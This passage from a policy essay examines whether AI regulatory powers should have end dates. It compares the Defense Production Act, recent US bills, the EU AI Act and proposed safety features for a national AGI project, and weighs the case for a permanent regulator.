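The US Defense Production Act has had default termination since Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, but Congress has renewed it more than 50 times. It lapsed in October 1990, as the United States was preparing for war with Iraq, and Congress restored it in August 1991. In the meantime, President George H. W. Bush used other laws to give military orders priority. The 2018 renewal set an end date of 30 September 2025 for most of the Act, so using those powers on AI companies after that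 date depends on a further extension.

Other features of the Act help explain why its end dates have had so little effect. It covers anything the president considers necessary for national defence, a term Congress has widened to include energy and emergency preparedness. Officials use it constantly, and the Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 priority orders a year. The House, the Senate or the president could refuse renewal, but all three want the armed forces to get their supplies. A president who used the Act to build a national AI project would be relying on a power whose end date almost nobody expects to matter.

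### A national project's safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven safety features for a US government project to build AGI:

1. Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and can dissent without being punished.
2. The project pauses when risks cross a set threshold.
3. A board of technical experts can approve or refuse major steps.
4. Internal auditors and a separate risk team check the work.
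5. A geopolitics division tracks rival countries and plans for crises.
6. A research programme develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. A plan sets limits on research done by AI itself.

None of these is an end date. The closest is in the second, which includes checkpoints where work stops unless the project can make a positive case that the next stage is safe. This is default termination, but only for a single step. The project would keep its staff, chips and models after failing a checkpoint, and could try again.

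The board would be stronger than the reviewers Britain appointed, because Congress would give it legal authority to stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one wider access. But Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership, and closing the project would abolish its members' jobs. They might therefore be poor judges of whether the project should close, even if they were good judges of whether the next model was safe.

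Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk team. Limiting who sees them is good for security, since a detailed report might help a thief or a rival state. To tell whether the safeguards were working, legislators outside the project would still need some figures, such as how many checkpoints it had failed and how often staff had used the dissent channel.

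Hastings-Woodhouse is mainly concerned with accidents, model theft and war, and the seven features address those dangers directly. The report does recommend that the geopolitics division plan for a power grab from within the project, and that leaders keep open the option of abandoning rapid AGI development if it proves unsafe. Both measures depend on the people running the project, who would be the hardest to remove if they decided to stay.

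Finke's five-year limit on training remains the clearest scholarly proposal for ending AI controls on a set date. Other scholars concentrate on dividing authority or defining how officials may use it. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as centres of power alongside the state, companies and the public, and propose a federal structure in which these groups check one another. That resembles the fourth feature, disagreement among those who hold power, but the structure doesn't require anyone to vote on whether a particular control should continue.

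Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specified when it could restart. The June directive was therefore fairly typical in leaving the conditions for restarting open. Perez argues that failures of AI agents (systems that act on their own) should be treated as normal, and proposes lasting emergency authority to interrupt such agents.

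A lasting authority could still issue temporary orders. If each order lapsed after 30 days unless officials renewed it with published reasons, it could end without the company having to persuade the government to lift it. Export control already has a similar holding category for newly controlled items. Items normally drop out of it after a year unless the Commerce Department extends the control or moves them to a permanent list, which it can do on its own. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could have placed the technical features that worried it in this category.

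### The measures side by side

The table describes the three bills of late 2026 together. Where an entry is "none reported", a bill's full text may still contain a provision.

| Measure | What ends it | How narrow it is | Who reviews the need for it | Who can block renewal | Is its use published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | A decision by the Commerce Department | Two models, but all foreign nationals | Nobody outside the department, unless a court rules | Nobody, since it needed no renewal | No, though the press obtained the letter |
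| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Repeal; no end date reported | Advanced models only, but with broad powers over them | None reported | Nobody, if there is no end date | None reported |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Apparently seven years without renewal | Testing of models above a computing threshold | None reported | Either chamber or the president | None reported |
| EU AI Act's delegated powers | An objection by the Parliament or the Council | Listed technical details | The Commission itself | The Parliament or the Council | Yes |
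| Defense Production Act | An end date, unless Congress renews it | Very broad | No dedicated outside reviewer | Either chamber or the president | Partly, in reports to Congress |
| National project with seven safety features | No end date among the seven | One project, covering the most advanced AI | A board and auditors inside the project | The board can refuse steps, but nobody votes on renewal | No, reports stay inside government |

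Default termination is clearest in the Defense Production Act, the oldest and broadest of these laws. The directive was the shortest-lived measure and had no end date. Six rows are too few to show that end dates are useless, but they do show that an end date is a poor guide to how long a power will last when everything else about it favours renewal.

### Whether a regulator has to be permanent

Drafters may leave out an end date because they expect the danger from AI to last. They may also think they will be lucky to pass a bill once, and doubt they could pass it again two years later against companies that have more money and know how the rules work. The most practical argument for permanence is that a temporary regulator might be too weak to do its job.

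A new regulator takes years to become useful. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counted as a "critical" incident. An AI regulator with a two-year term could face two renewal votes before it had finished its definitions. Under the SAFE AI draft, a two-year limit counted from the day of enactment would leave most of the rules in force for only six months.

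Staffing is another difficulty. The institute examined a different framework, in which CAISI would have to test each advanced model before release, but the company could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. It concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. Engineers who can test these models can earn far more in industry, and a job that might disappear is harder to fill. If each renewal vote had a 10 percent chance of failing, the regulator's powers would have a 27 percent chance of lapsing over three votes.

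Companies might also obey a temporary regulator less readily. If a regulator ordered a company to stop a training run five months before its powers expired, the company could appeal and hope the powers lapsed first. The company would also have less reason to invest in long-term safety work, or to tell inspectors about problems that a future government might ignore. Companies often want stable rules. After the June directive, Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" that applied equally to all leading developers.

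These drawbacks are real, but most of them result from a badly timed end date. The law could start the two-year term when the powers take effect and end them no later than four years after enactment, so that officials could not gain time by delaying. A savings clause could keep an existing order in force until an appeal is finished, which would remove most of the benefit of waiting for the powers to expire.

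Congress could also make the agency permanent and its strongest powers temporary. Engineers could then spend their careers testing models and inspecting data centres, while Congress voted every two years on whether to renew the power to refuse or stop a training run. CAISI shows that testing doesn't depend on a power to block. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It continued under a new name after a change of government, and by May 2026 it had similar agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. But it has worked alongside a government willing to use export controls, so nobody knows how cooperative the companies would be without that threat.

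People enlist in the US army despite the two-year limit on its funding, and companies obey orders under the Defense Production Act even when it is close to expiring, because they are almost certain that Congress will renew both. An AI regulator could probably recruit staff and be obeyed if people were as sure of its renewal, but its end date would then be about as weak a threat as the army's funding limit.
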